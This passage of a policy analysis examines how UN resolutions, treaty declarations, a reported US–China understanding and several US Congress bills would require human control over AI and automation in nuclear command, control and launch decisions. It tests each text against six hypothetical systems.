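A demand for human control doesn't deny that AI has benefits, and the three Western governments, which had made a similar promise, could have accepted it with a reservation. They may have had other reasons for not doing so. Their own formula lets each government decide which actions are "critical", and the Assembly's demand contains no such exemption. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the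 Indian think tank ORF, argues similarly that they were avoiding commitments that might constrain them later. It reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in which American, Chinese and Russian sources all identify uses for AI in early warning, command and targeting. These explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from how the states voted and what they want from AI, and none of the three Western governments gave such a reason.

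Russia objected to the forum. Its delegate told the committee that AI's nuclear aspects could not sensibly be separated from the wider strategic balance, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss them. He also said the resolution was premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, and urged other delegations to vote against it.

The argument about definitions is the more serious of the two. As the Russian delegate pointed out, governments can interpret any commitment as they like if its terms are undefined, and the doctrine paragraph shows how. But the argument is less persuasive against the demand in paragraph 1, which covers every command system, with or without AI, and so doesn't require a definition of AI. The meaning of "human control" remains unsettled, and Russia had a point there. Switzerland, which supported the resolution,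 also thought that it neglected what is specific to human control in the nuclear field.

Supporters described the resolution's scope differently. Australia spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the text concerns systems. Iran said that nuclear decision-making must never pass to "autonomous systems". Zimbabwe wanted neither "computer systems" nor AI to make decisions related to launch, which would include the rule-based trigger. Egypt wanted to go further and examine AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons. It regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it.

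India came closest to objecting to the range of technology covered. Its delegate affirmed that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, then argued that AI might improve nuclear command and control and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". Taken literally, this is an argument for naming particular uses or kinds of AI instead of AI in general. India also thought some of the concepts lacked a common interpretation, so its position partly overlaps with Russia's.

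According to RSIS's summary, Pakistan argued that the resolution was too narrow because AI creates nuclear risks beyond command systems. Pakistan also said the text overlooked differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. The disclosure point is relevant to the request for published doctrine.

The same analysis describes China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, which doesn't reveal much because Russia and the Western three had given different reasons. China's vote is still informative because it follows the pattern of the Seoul Blueprint. Both times, China withheld its support at a large meeting from a text that covered more functions than the Lima sentence, so the abstention doesn't show whether it dislikes the wider scope or the large meeting.

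"Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend, but neither the Western statement nor the Russian and Indian explanations contain an objection to it. Australia thought the resolution sent an important "demand signal".

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, which dealt with military AI in general and arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. These five governments evidently tolerate UN discussion of military AI, so their difficulty with the nuclear resolution was probably its subject or its wording.

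According to Klare, the United States supported a similar general resolution in 2024, under Biden. In 2025 it told the committee that the new one risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, and in the debate it rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI. These remarks were about AI in general, not resolution 80/23, but a government with this view would have had reason to vote against any UN text on AI, however mild. Eight states voted against even the paragraph that put the nuclear item on the next year's agenda. That paragraph places no limits on weapons, which suggests that some governments did not want the Assembly to keep discussing the subject.

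### The two nuclear treaties

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place to reconcile the different wordings. Unlike the General Assembly, it meets under a treaty that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states have joined, and the American and French governments had affirmed human control in their reports to it. The conference ended without agreement, so no draft language on AI became a commitment.

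The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright. On 4 December 2026, in the declaration of its first review conference, its 75 parties warned of AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

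This wording improves on resolution 80/23 by mentioning early warning, so a country could not easily argue that it excludes software that judges alarms. But its account of the danger is narrower, because it refers to "new technologies," and the Soviet system that raised the false alarm in 1983 would hardly count as new today. As the Associated Press reports it, though, the call for human control applies to the weapons themselves, so it need not depend on the technology's age.

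The declaration has little practical effect. Its parties have renounced nuclear weapons, so they have no launch systems to bring under human control, and nuclear-armed states did not attend. It is mainly useful as evidence of what governments think. Besides the parties, 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty took part and 46 others came as observers. This brought attendance to almost 150 of the UN's 193 members, though observers do not necessarily support the declaration.

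### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI one-on-one with China. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The two leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

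US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning.

He first said that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. This version covers every military decision, but it assumes that the machine makes the decision and calls only for a human to be involved.

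He then said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This restricts the machine and is stricter, though it applies only to major actions. Later in the interview he said both countries agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This last version names no technology, so it would forbid a rule-based launch trigger as well as an AI agent, at least if nobody took part at the time of launch.

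Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch is surely a major military action, so the understanding implicitly covers it. His wording is weaker than the Lima sentence, which requires human control, because an officer who merely forwards an AI agent's recommendation is involved but not in control.

### What "SI" might include

AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field. If the Shenzhen understanding used the word in this sense, it would exclude classifiers, rule-based software and the language models that armed forces have tested for summarising reports, and it might not cover any system that a military now operates.

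The administration seems to use the term much more loosely. Reuters treats it as a name for AI in general, and the September dialogue on "super intelligence" was a dialogue on AI. On this reading, the understanding covers current language models and AI agents. A classifier that labels infrared flashes is also AI by most definitions, but few people would call it super-intelligent, so an official who wanted to exempt it could use the name as an excuse. A rule-based launch trigger is the least likely to count. Bessent's three versions also differ most on this system, since the last would forbid it whatever "SI" means.

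A term based on intelligence is poorly suited to human-control pledges, because a simple program connected to a nuclear launch system can be more dangerous than a far more capable model that only schedules maintenance.

Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is broader than what Bessent described because it covers AI in general, not only military decisions, and "control" is a stronger word than "involved". It is also less specific, since a government could say it keeps AI under human control because its officials approve each system before use, even if the system then acts alone. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

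Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the point about military decisions, so nobody can settle these differences by consulting the agreement. In Lima, the two governments published the same phrase in English. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is weaker because it consists of a treasury secretary's spoken summary and a Chinese account with a different scope.

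The Shenzhen understanding does show that the current American administration accepts a human role in principle and is willing to say so jointly with China, which was uncertain when Biden left office. It also suggests that the forum matters a great deal to both governments. Neither voted for the UN resolution, which the Assembly had negotiated for months and which set out its terms in writing, yet within a year both were describing an agreement on the same general principle. However, the Shenzhen understanding required less of them, since it included no request to publish doctrine and left them free to describe its terms differently.

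Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could put the agreement in writing there, though AsiaOne mentions only tariffs as business for that meeting.

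## What would the bills in the US Congress forbid?

Nobody could enforce the Lima sentence or the Shenzhen understanding in an American court. Congress could make human control of nuclear weapons a legal duty for the United States, but so far it has only stated a policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Several bills would go further. Together they would bar the Defense Department from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, carry one out or choose the targets, though no single bill clearly forbids all three. None had become law as of early December 2026.

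### The 2023 bill on autonomous launch

The earliest of these bills is the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 2894 in April 2023, and a Senate companion, S. 1394, followed on 1 May. Both died in committee. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the Senate bill as having died on 3 January 2025, when that Congress expired.

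The sponsors mentioned artificial intelligence in the title and in a non-binding "sense of Congress" that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The legally binding part covers autonomous weapons systems instead. It would have barred federal spending on using them to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, unless they were under "meaningful human control".

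The sponsors took their definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines one as a weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition depends only on what the system does, so a model trained on data and a program of fixed rules both count if they pick targets and attack them unaided. The sponsors also specified the definition as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting its directive.

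Even so, the ban might have missed a rule-based trigger that fires when contact with the capital is lost. Such a trigger engages targets without human help, but planners chose those targets long before. A government could therefore argue that the trigger doesn't select targets and so isn't an autonomous weapons system.

The bill's definition of "meaningful human control" requires humans to control both "the selection and engagement of targets" and "the time, location, and manner of use". The trigger clearly fails the second requirement, because nobody controls when it fires. But the test applies only to autonomous weapons, and whether the trigger counts as one is disputed.

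The two definitions also seem to leave the exception for systems under meaningful human control covering almost nothing, unless a commander who sets limits in advance counts as being in control. A machine that selects and engages targets by itself is, almost by definition, outside human control of selection and engagement. The directive requires less than meaningful human control. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this does not mean manual control. A commander can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

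The bill would have banned only spending on the use of an autonomous launch system, so it would not have stopped the Pentagon from developing or buying one. It would not have covered a classifier that labels infrared flashes, because a classifier is not a weapon, or a language model that briefs the president. In the bill's findings, the sponsors quoted the American promise to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing nuclear decisions. But findings only explain why Congress is acting, and the funding ban did not extend to informing.

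### Section 1638, the provision in force

Congress enacted section 1638 in December 2024. Its central sentence, reproduced in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, declares it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress listed three ways AI could do so: through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

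Section 1638 is a statement of policy, which records an aim. Officials are supposed to take it into account, and members of Congress can quote it to them in hearings, but courts seldom enforce such a statement by itself. A prohibition would bar an official from doing something, or the department from spending money on it, and an official who ignored it would break the law. Section 1638 assigns no duty to any official and withholds no money. AGORA's summary, which states that the section "requires" positive human actions to remain intact, makes it sound stronger than it is.

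Congress did not define "positive human actions", but the phrase most naturally means deliberate acts that a launch requires, such as a crew checking the codes in a message and turning the keys. On this reading, an officer who can only halt a countdown does not meet the requirement, because the missiles will launch if the officer does nothing. The phrase is more exact than "human involvement" or "in the loop", which could describe either arrangement.

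But the section protects only the execution of the president's decisions. Congress assumed that the president would make those decisions, and it did not require a human between an AI warning system and the president's advisers. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it more generously in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that it ensures final authorisation stays under human control. Sunny Gandhi, one of Encode's vice presidents, said there had previously been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". If so, the section, although it forbids nothing, is the first such law.

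In the same section, Congress welcomed opportunities to use AI to make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, and to plan more efficiently so as to reduce collateral damage. It also wanted better models of how warheads function, which help the government maintain the nuclear stockpile. But it warned that such tools must not make the country's most important strategic assets easier to compromise. The section doesn't define AI, so it's unclear whether these statements cover the old rule-based software in the warning system.

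### Three Senate proposals in 2026

Congress returned to the subject because of a dispute over the Pentagon's contracts with AI suppliers. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. Several senators, mainly Democrats, then wrote bills on those two subjects and also on nuclear weapons.

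Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in March. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted the Coons–Reed text in its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, and the Republican majority accepted it.

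| Text | Forbidden technology | Forbidden nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | AI | "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" |
| Gillibrand | AI | Execution, as in Slotkin's bill, and also "the selection of targets" |
| Coons and Reed | AI or "autonomy" | "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" |
| Senate committee | AI or autonomy | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" |

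### Does the legal definition of AI include rule-based software?

Slotkin, Gillibrand, and Coons and Reed all took their definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401). Under that act, AI is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the same definition, AI systems use inputs from machines and humans to perceive their surroundings, whether real or virtual, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and apply "model inference" to work out possible conclusions or actions.

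Neither sentence mentions learning from data, so rule-based software is not automatically outside the definition. Early-warning software fits it rather well, even if engineers wrote every rule by hand. The software perceives by taking in readings from satellites and radar, models a missile's flight by turning those readings into a track, and infers from the track where the missile will land.

The launch trigger is harder to classify. It satisfies the first sentence of the definition, because people set its objective and its decision would influence a real environment. But it only compares a few readings with fixed conditions and builds no model in the ordinary sense, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it performs no "model inference" and is not AI. A critic could reply that the second sentence only describes how AI systems usually work, or that a stored status such as "capital not answering"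 is a very simple model. The act does not define "model", and both readings are reasonable. The definition may therefore cover useful warning software but exclude the trigger, which is the most dangerous machine.

The government would also have a practical reason to prefer the narrow reading. Computers aim land-based missiles, and an automatic fuze sets off a warhead when it reaches the right point. If any system that applies fixed rules to sensor readings counted as AI, this equipment might be covered, and Slotkin's ban on AI in "launching or detonating" would then make the existing arsenal illegal to use. Congress obviously does not intend that, but a reading narrow enough to exclude the fuze would probably exclude the trigger too.

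Coons and Reed avoided this problem by adding a second term. They defined "autonomy" as a capability that enables an action of a system "to be automatic" or, within set boundaries, to govern itself "with minimal human oversight". A rule-based trigger acts automatically, so the definition covers it whether or not it is AI. The term would be far too broad in a ban that covered execution, much of which is already automatic, but they applied it only to the launch decision. Their wording is the best of the three at specifying which technology is covered.

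### Carrying out an order

Slotkin's ban concerns what happens after somebody has decided to launch. Suppose the president orders a launch, and an AI system encodes the order, selects a working communications link and sends the message to the crews. A human alone made the decision, but the Pentagon would still be using AI "for the execution of launching" a nuclear weapon. The ban could forbid a tool that only relays a human's order through a damaged network. Slotkin's bill has no exception for AI that makes strategic communications more secure, which Congress had welcomed in section 1638.

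The ban would not cover AI advice. The president's advisers could use a language model to judge that an attack was real, recommend a large counterstrike and draft the briefing. If the president simply agreed and human staff sent the order, nobody would have used AI to execute the strike, even though the model had done most of the analysis.

*AI Guardrails Act*, a one-page explanation from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, argues that "the decision to launch nuclear weapons" should belong only to the commander in chief, "not machines". It is odd, then, that the bill bans AI from executing a launch rather than from deciding on one. The ban does protect the decision indirectly, because if a machine decided on war, AI could not carry out the decision. It offers less protection if an officer passes on the machine's conclusion as an order, because launch crews underground cannot tell how the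 order came about.

Slotkin's bill allows no waiver for nuclear launch, however well the AI performs, which is stricter than anything in the diplomatic texts. This matches her office's view that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". By contrast, the bill would let the defence secretary waive the separate ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time if a weapon makes mistakes no more often than trained people do.

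### Choosing the targets

Gillibrand's bill would keep the ban on execution and also forbid AI in "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". This second ban would apply even in peacetime, when planners fill the black book with options for the president. The bill does not define how much help counts as selection. It would clearly forbid a program that makes the final choice, but it might not forbid one that ranks 500 possible targets for a human planner. Another passage allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" as long as it does not replace accountable human judgement. Pentagon lawyers would surely cite that passage to defend the ranking program, and Section 1638, which is favorable to AI in planning, would support their case. Opponents would answer that the specific nuclear ban overrides the general policy.

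She also proposed a review process for "high-consequence" uses of AI. An under secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve each use after testing, and the armed services committees would normally be told 15 days before deployment. The list of uses that the defence secretary must submit for review starts with AI for nuclear target selection and launch, but another section of the bill bans that outright, so there would be nothing to approve. AI in early warning would benefit more from such a review, but the list doesn't name it. The secretary could add it, because the bill's definition of a high-consequence use mentions nuclear command and control in general.

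The bill's description of the accountable human may be its most useful part for human-control pledges. That person needs training in how the system fails, access to the information behind its important outputs "to the extent technically feasible", and the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. An officer who could only click to forward a threat assessment would not meet these requirements, which the 2022 statement does not include.

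The Senate committee did not adopt the targeting ban, as Liang notes.

### Making the decision

The committee's text covers the step that both Slotkin and Gillibrand left out of their bans, but its use of the word "for" is ambiguous. Coons and Reed wrote that the secretary "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to initiate a launch. Most readers would take this to mean that a machine may not make the decision, and that reading is much more plausible, especially as Congress had just endorsed AI in early warning. But "for the decision" could also cover a satellite that automatically reports a missile launch, because the president relies on its reports, and the ban would then shut down the warning system. A short clause permitting systems that only inform the decision would remove the doubt.

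Read narrowly, the ban resembles the Lima sentence and has the same gaps. It would let an AI agent carry out the president's order and a language model write the briefing, and it would arguably permit a trigger that a leader armed in advance. On the trigger, the Coons–Reed bill is clear about the technology but vague about the function, while Slotkin's bill is clear about the function but vague about the technology.

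The prohibitions in Coons and Reed's bill begin with the words "Except as may be provided in another statute", so Congress could make an exception by passing another law, but the defence secretary could not waive the nuclear ban. The bill exempts some weapons from its review process, including some that no human continuously monitors, but it does not exempt them from the nuclear ban. The ban applies to the secretary and not the president, probably to avoid a constitutional dispute over launch authority.

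News coverage blurred the difference between deciding and launching. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's bill "essentially bans" AI or autonomous technology "to launch nuclear weapons", a description that fits Slotkin's bill better.

### Where the 2027 defence bill stands

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so adding these proposals to it is the most promising way to get any of them into law. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, and the House committee approved its own by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Section 1647 in the list of contents of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has the same heading as the main section of the Coons–Reed bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee mentions "prohibited uses" of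 AI in its summary but does not say there whether any of them are nuclear.

The House version is weaker. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, and require the new policy to preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use of force". Officials would have to identify which commanders or operators authorise, supervise and stop an attack. Neither Basumallik's team nor Liang mentions a nuclear ban when describing the House committee's bill. The bill's general language would presumably apply to nuclear weapons with autonomous functions, but the Pentagon would write the rules.

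The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it to protest President Trump's war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's bill a week earlier for the same reason. House leaders arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that lacks the votes to pass the Senate.

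The Senate made little visible progress after that. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion on 27 July to take up the bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, still referred to the authorisation bill by its Senate number, S. 4784.

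In early December, the nuclear ban was still a proposal, and only in the Senate's bill. If the Senate passes that bill, negotiators will have to reconcile its detailed text with a House version that leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. The bill's chances depend largely on disputes about Iran and voting that are unrelated to AI.

### Would Congress only be repeating existing policy?

Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her proposals to enter the committee's basic text, which she said would show agreement between the parties. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she said. Gillibrand wanted "clear rules of the road that keep humans in charge". In a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), Coons and Reed argued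 that the United States has to adopt military AI quickly because China and Russia are doing so, but that "speed must be matched with care".

One objection to the bills is that a law may be superfluous if everyone already agrees that machines must not launch nuclear weapons and the Pentagon already has a policy against it. An April 2023 news article, reposted by techyes, raised this question about the Lieu bill, which it described as codifying existing rules.

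The objection is weaker than it looks, because an administration can change its own policy without Congress. In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. He has kept the promise of a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but a later president could drop it. The "any lawful use" rule makes the difference between policy and law more important. When only a policy forbids a use, the Pentagon can lift the policy and then expect its suppliers to go along, but the contract gives it no right to a use that a statute forbids.

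The bills would write only part of existing policy into law. The current promise covers both informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Slotkin's proposal addresses executing them, the Senate committee's addresses the decision itself, and nobody proposed a ban or a compulsory human check for every critical step that informs the president. A future administration could claim that a narrow statute sets out all its obligations and drop the rest of the policy. Congress could prevent that by adding that the ban does not replace any stricter policy.

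Hegseth has opposed limits more generally, saying in January that the Pentagon would judge AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". This is an argument against companies that impose their own conditions, but a weak one against limits set by Congress, which decides what is lawful. Vice President JD Vance, however, has urged Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war, so the administration is not united against the principle of human control.

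A July bill by House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would include a nuclear strike with such a weapon. But because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, so an officer who merely watched an automatic launch might satisfy the bill. That is a poor standard for nuclear missiles, though the sponsors may have found it acceptable for drones.

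Another worry is that detailed rules on AI will go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress prescribes a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, it could set the policy to expire after one or two years, which would force a review. That makes sense for testing procedures. It suits a nuclear ban less well, because the principle that a human decides does not depend on the state of the technology, although the definition of AI does. An expiry date would also make the ban's renewal depend on the next dispute over a defence bill.

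Congress would have trouble checking whether the Pentagon was complying, because nuclear command systems are secret. Slotkin's nuclear ban includes no reporting requirement. Coons and Reed would require the department to report to the defence committees every year until 2037 on how it was applying their rules, which would at least give members with security clearances a chance to ask about compliance.

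## Does any of these texts separate generative AI from older automation?

None of the human-control pledges mentions generative AI as a class. This section compares seven of them: the 2022 statement, the Lima sentence of 2024, H.R. 2894, section 1638, Slotkin's S. 4113, resolution 80/23 and the reported Shenzhen understanding of 2026. When applied to the same six machines, all seven treat a language model the same way as older software used at a similar step towards a launch. They differ mainly in which of those steps need a human. Some also cover only certain technologies, and the system most likely to fall outside their coverage is a simple automatic launch trigger, the most dangerous of the six.

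### Six test systems

The six systems are imaginary, but militaries have built or planned some of them and could assemble the others from existing parts.

- A, the trigger: software with fixed rules releases launch orders when sensors register nuclear explosions and the leadership stops answering. A leader switched it on earlier, but nobody takes part at the moment of launch.
- B, the warning software: it reports a missile attack when satellite and radar readings pass fixed thresholds.
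- C, the classifier: engineers trained it on infrared images, and it labels each new flash "launch" or "no launch".
- D, the summariser: a language model condenses intelligence reports into a page for the leader's advisers.
- E, the adviser: a multimodal model reads satellite imagery and reports, writes an assessment and recommends one of the prepared strike options.
- F, the sending agent: after a leader has ordered a launch, an AI agent formats the order, picks a working communications link and sends it to the crews, who still turn the keys.

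The trigger and the warning software are rule-based automation. The classifier learned from data but produces only labels. The last three systems run on generative models.

In the table, "covered" means the text forbids the system or requires a human to control or take part in the step the system performs. "Not covered" means a state could let the system perform its step with no human check and still comply with the text. "Unclear" means a government lawyer and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the text covers the system. The marks describe each text's wording, not its legal force. A state may often use a covered system as long as a human controls it.

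| Text | A: trigger | B: warning software | C: classifier | D: summariser | E: adviser | F: sending agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 statement | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| 2024 Lima sentence | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| H.R. 2894 | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
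| Section 1638 | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| S. 4113 | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Resolution 80/23 | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| 2026 Shenzhen understanding | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these texts separates generative AI from older automation. The summariser, which generates prose, gets the same mark under every text as the warning software, which follows written rules, and the classifier, which learned from data. The adviser is also generative, but its marks differ from the summariser's under two texts because it recommends what to do.

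### Systems that inform a decision

Five of the seven texts do not cover warning or summarising. The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, S. 4113 covers the execution of a launch, and H.R. 2894 covers weapons that select and attack targets. Section 1638 protects the steps that carry out the president's orders, and Encode, which helped develop it, says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions and major actions, which do not include reports of incoming missiles.

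The 2022 statement covers work that informs a decision, but a government could exempt the warning software, the classifier and the summariser by denying that their work is "critical". It would be much harder to exempt the adviser this way. The adviser judges whether an attack is real and then picks a response, which informs a leader's decision most directly, so the statement requires a human to control it.

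It is unclear whether the UN resolution covers any of the four systems that inform a decision. The Assembly's demand applies to "command, control and communications systems", and states disagree about whether that includes warning and planning. The case for covering the adviser is somewhat stronger, because the Assembly also expressed concern in the preamble about "artificial intelligence-driven decision-making". A state could still argue that its adviser runs on an ordinary intelligence network and is not part of the nuclear command system.

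The adviser is marked "not covered" under the Lima sentence because the sentence doesn't specify how much time or information a leader needs. As long as the president is free to refuse the model's recommendation, a government can say that a human decided. A critic could reasonably object that a president with less than ten minutes to decide may simply accept the recommendation, which makes it doubtful that a human really controls the decision.

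How the Shenzhen understanding applies to an AI adviser depends on what counts as a decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of decisions that the machine "makes", while Reuters paraphrased this as military decisions that "use" AI. The paraphrase is broader because it includes a president's decision to follow a model's advice. But that president is also "involved", so even the broader reading might not require anyone to check the advice. Choosing which option to recommend might also count as a decision, in which case a human would have to take part in that choice.

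Neither government has clarified this. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the understanding will work. The results of the leaders' September summit, as listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), include no promise of human control.

These gaps matter because the Pentagon most wants AI for the kind of work the summariser and the adviser do. Scharre and Depp report that it is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it has used AI to support analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Those tasks were not nuclear, but a staff that relies on such a tool in a conventional war would probably keep using it if the war turned nuclear, without anyone having to decide to "put AI into nuclear command".

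### When warning software does more than warn

The table assumes that system B only informs people. Russian practice does not fit that assumption neatly, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a detailed account of Russia's nuclear forces. Normally, command posts would probably have to confirm an attack signal from the warning satellites. But if there were more than a certain number of signs of an attack, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically, and duty officers would then judge whether to believe it.

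In the Soviet Union, the signal also worked as a lock. The supreme commander could not issue the launch order and authorising codes until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, based either on satellite detection confirmed by radar or on radar data alone. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order officers to generate the signal by hand. The designers probably wanted the lock to prevent a mistaken launch, but it also stopped the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone.

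A false alarm in such a system would mislead the leaders and open the lock at the same time. The Lima sentence would still not require a human to control the warning software, because the leaders would make the decision. The 2022 statement would seem to require human control, because opening a lock on the weapons looks like part of executing a decision. The same program could therefore move from "unclear" to "covered" because of what engineers had connected it to, even if its code stayed the same.

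Governments are unlikely to accept an interpretation of human control that forbids automatic warning altogether. Russia's defence ministry, quoted in TWZ's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System*, presents its network's detection "in a fully automatic mode" as an achievement.

### The agent that sends the order

Four of the texts cover the sending agent, which is more than cover any other system. The 2022 statement requires a human to control formatting and sending an order because that step is part of executing a decision. The resolution covers the agent because a system that carries launch orders is a communications system. The Lima sentence doesn't cover it, because a leader has already decided by the time the agent acts. H.R. 2894 doesn't either, because an agent that passes on an order is not a weapon and chooses no targets.

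Section 1638 and S. 4113 both cover the agent. Under section 1638, the Pentagon could use it as long as it did not weaken the checks on whether an order is genuine or replace the human acts that a launch requires. S. 4113 would ban it outright. The bill is stricter than the Office of Senator Slotkin's explanation that it ensures "a human is on the switch", because it would ban the agent even if crews still turned the keys.

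These two texts separate AI from some older automation, but not generative AI from other AI. S. 4113 would forbid an old rule-based relay from doing the agent's job only if the relay counted as AI, which is doubtful.

The Shenzhen understanding is again unclear because Bessent described it in several ways. In one version, no major operation should start without human involvement. The agent meets that condition, since a leader gave the order and crews turn the keys. Another version forbids the machine to be "autonomous" in major military actions, which the agent may violate if nobody checks the message before it goes out.

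### The trigger and the Perimeter system

Only the 2022 statement and the UN resolution clearly cover the trigger. The statement requires a human to control the execution of a launch, and in an automatic launch no human does. In the item just before that promise, France, the United Kingdom and the United States also say they keep their nuclear weapons under "persistent positive control", which is hard to reconcile with a machine that fires by itself. The resolution applies to whole command systems, with or without AI, although a leader could claim to control the trigger by having set its conditions.

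The other five texts leave room for argument. The Lima sentence and the Shenzhen understanding do not settle whether a leader who armed the trigger in advance counts as having controlled the decision or been involved in it. H.R. 2894 might not cover a trigger whose targets planners chose long before. Section 1638 and S. 4113 apply only to AI, and a few fixed rules may not count as AI.

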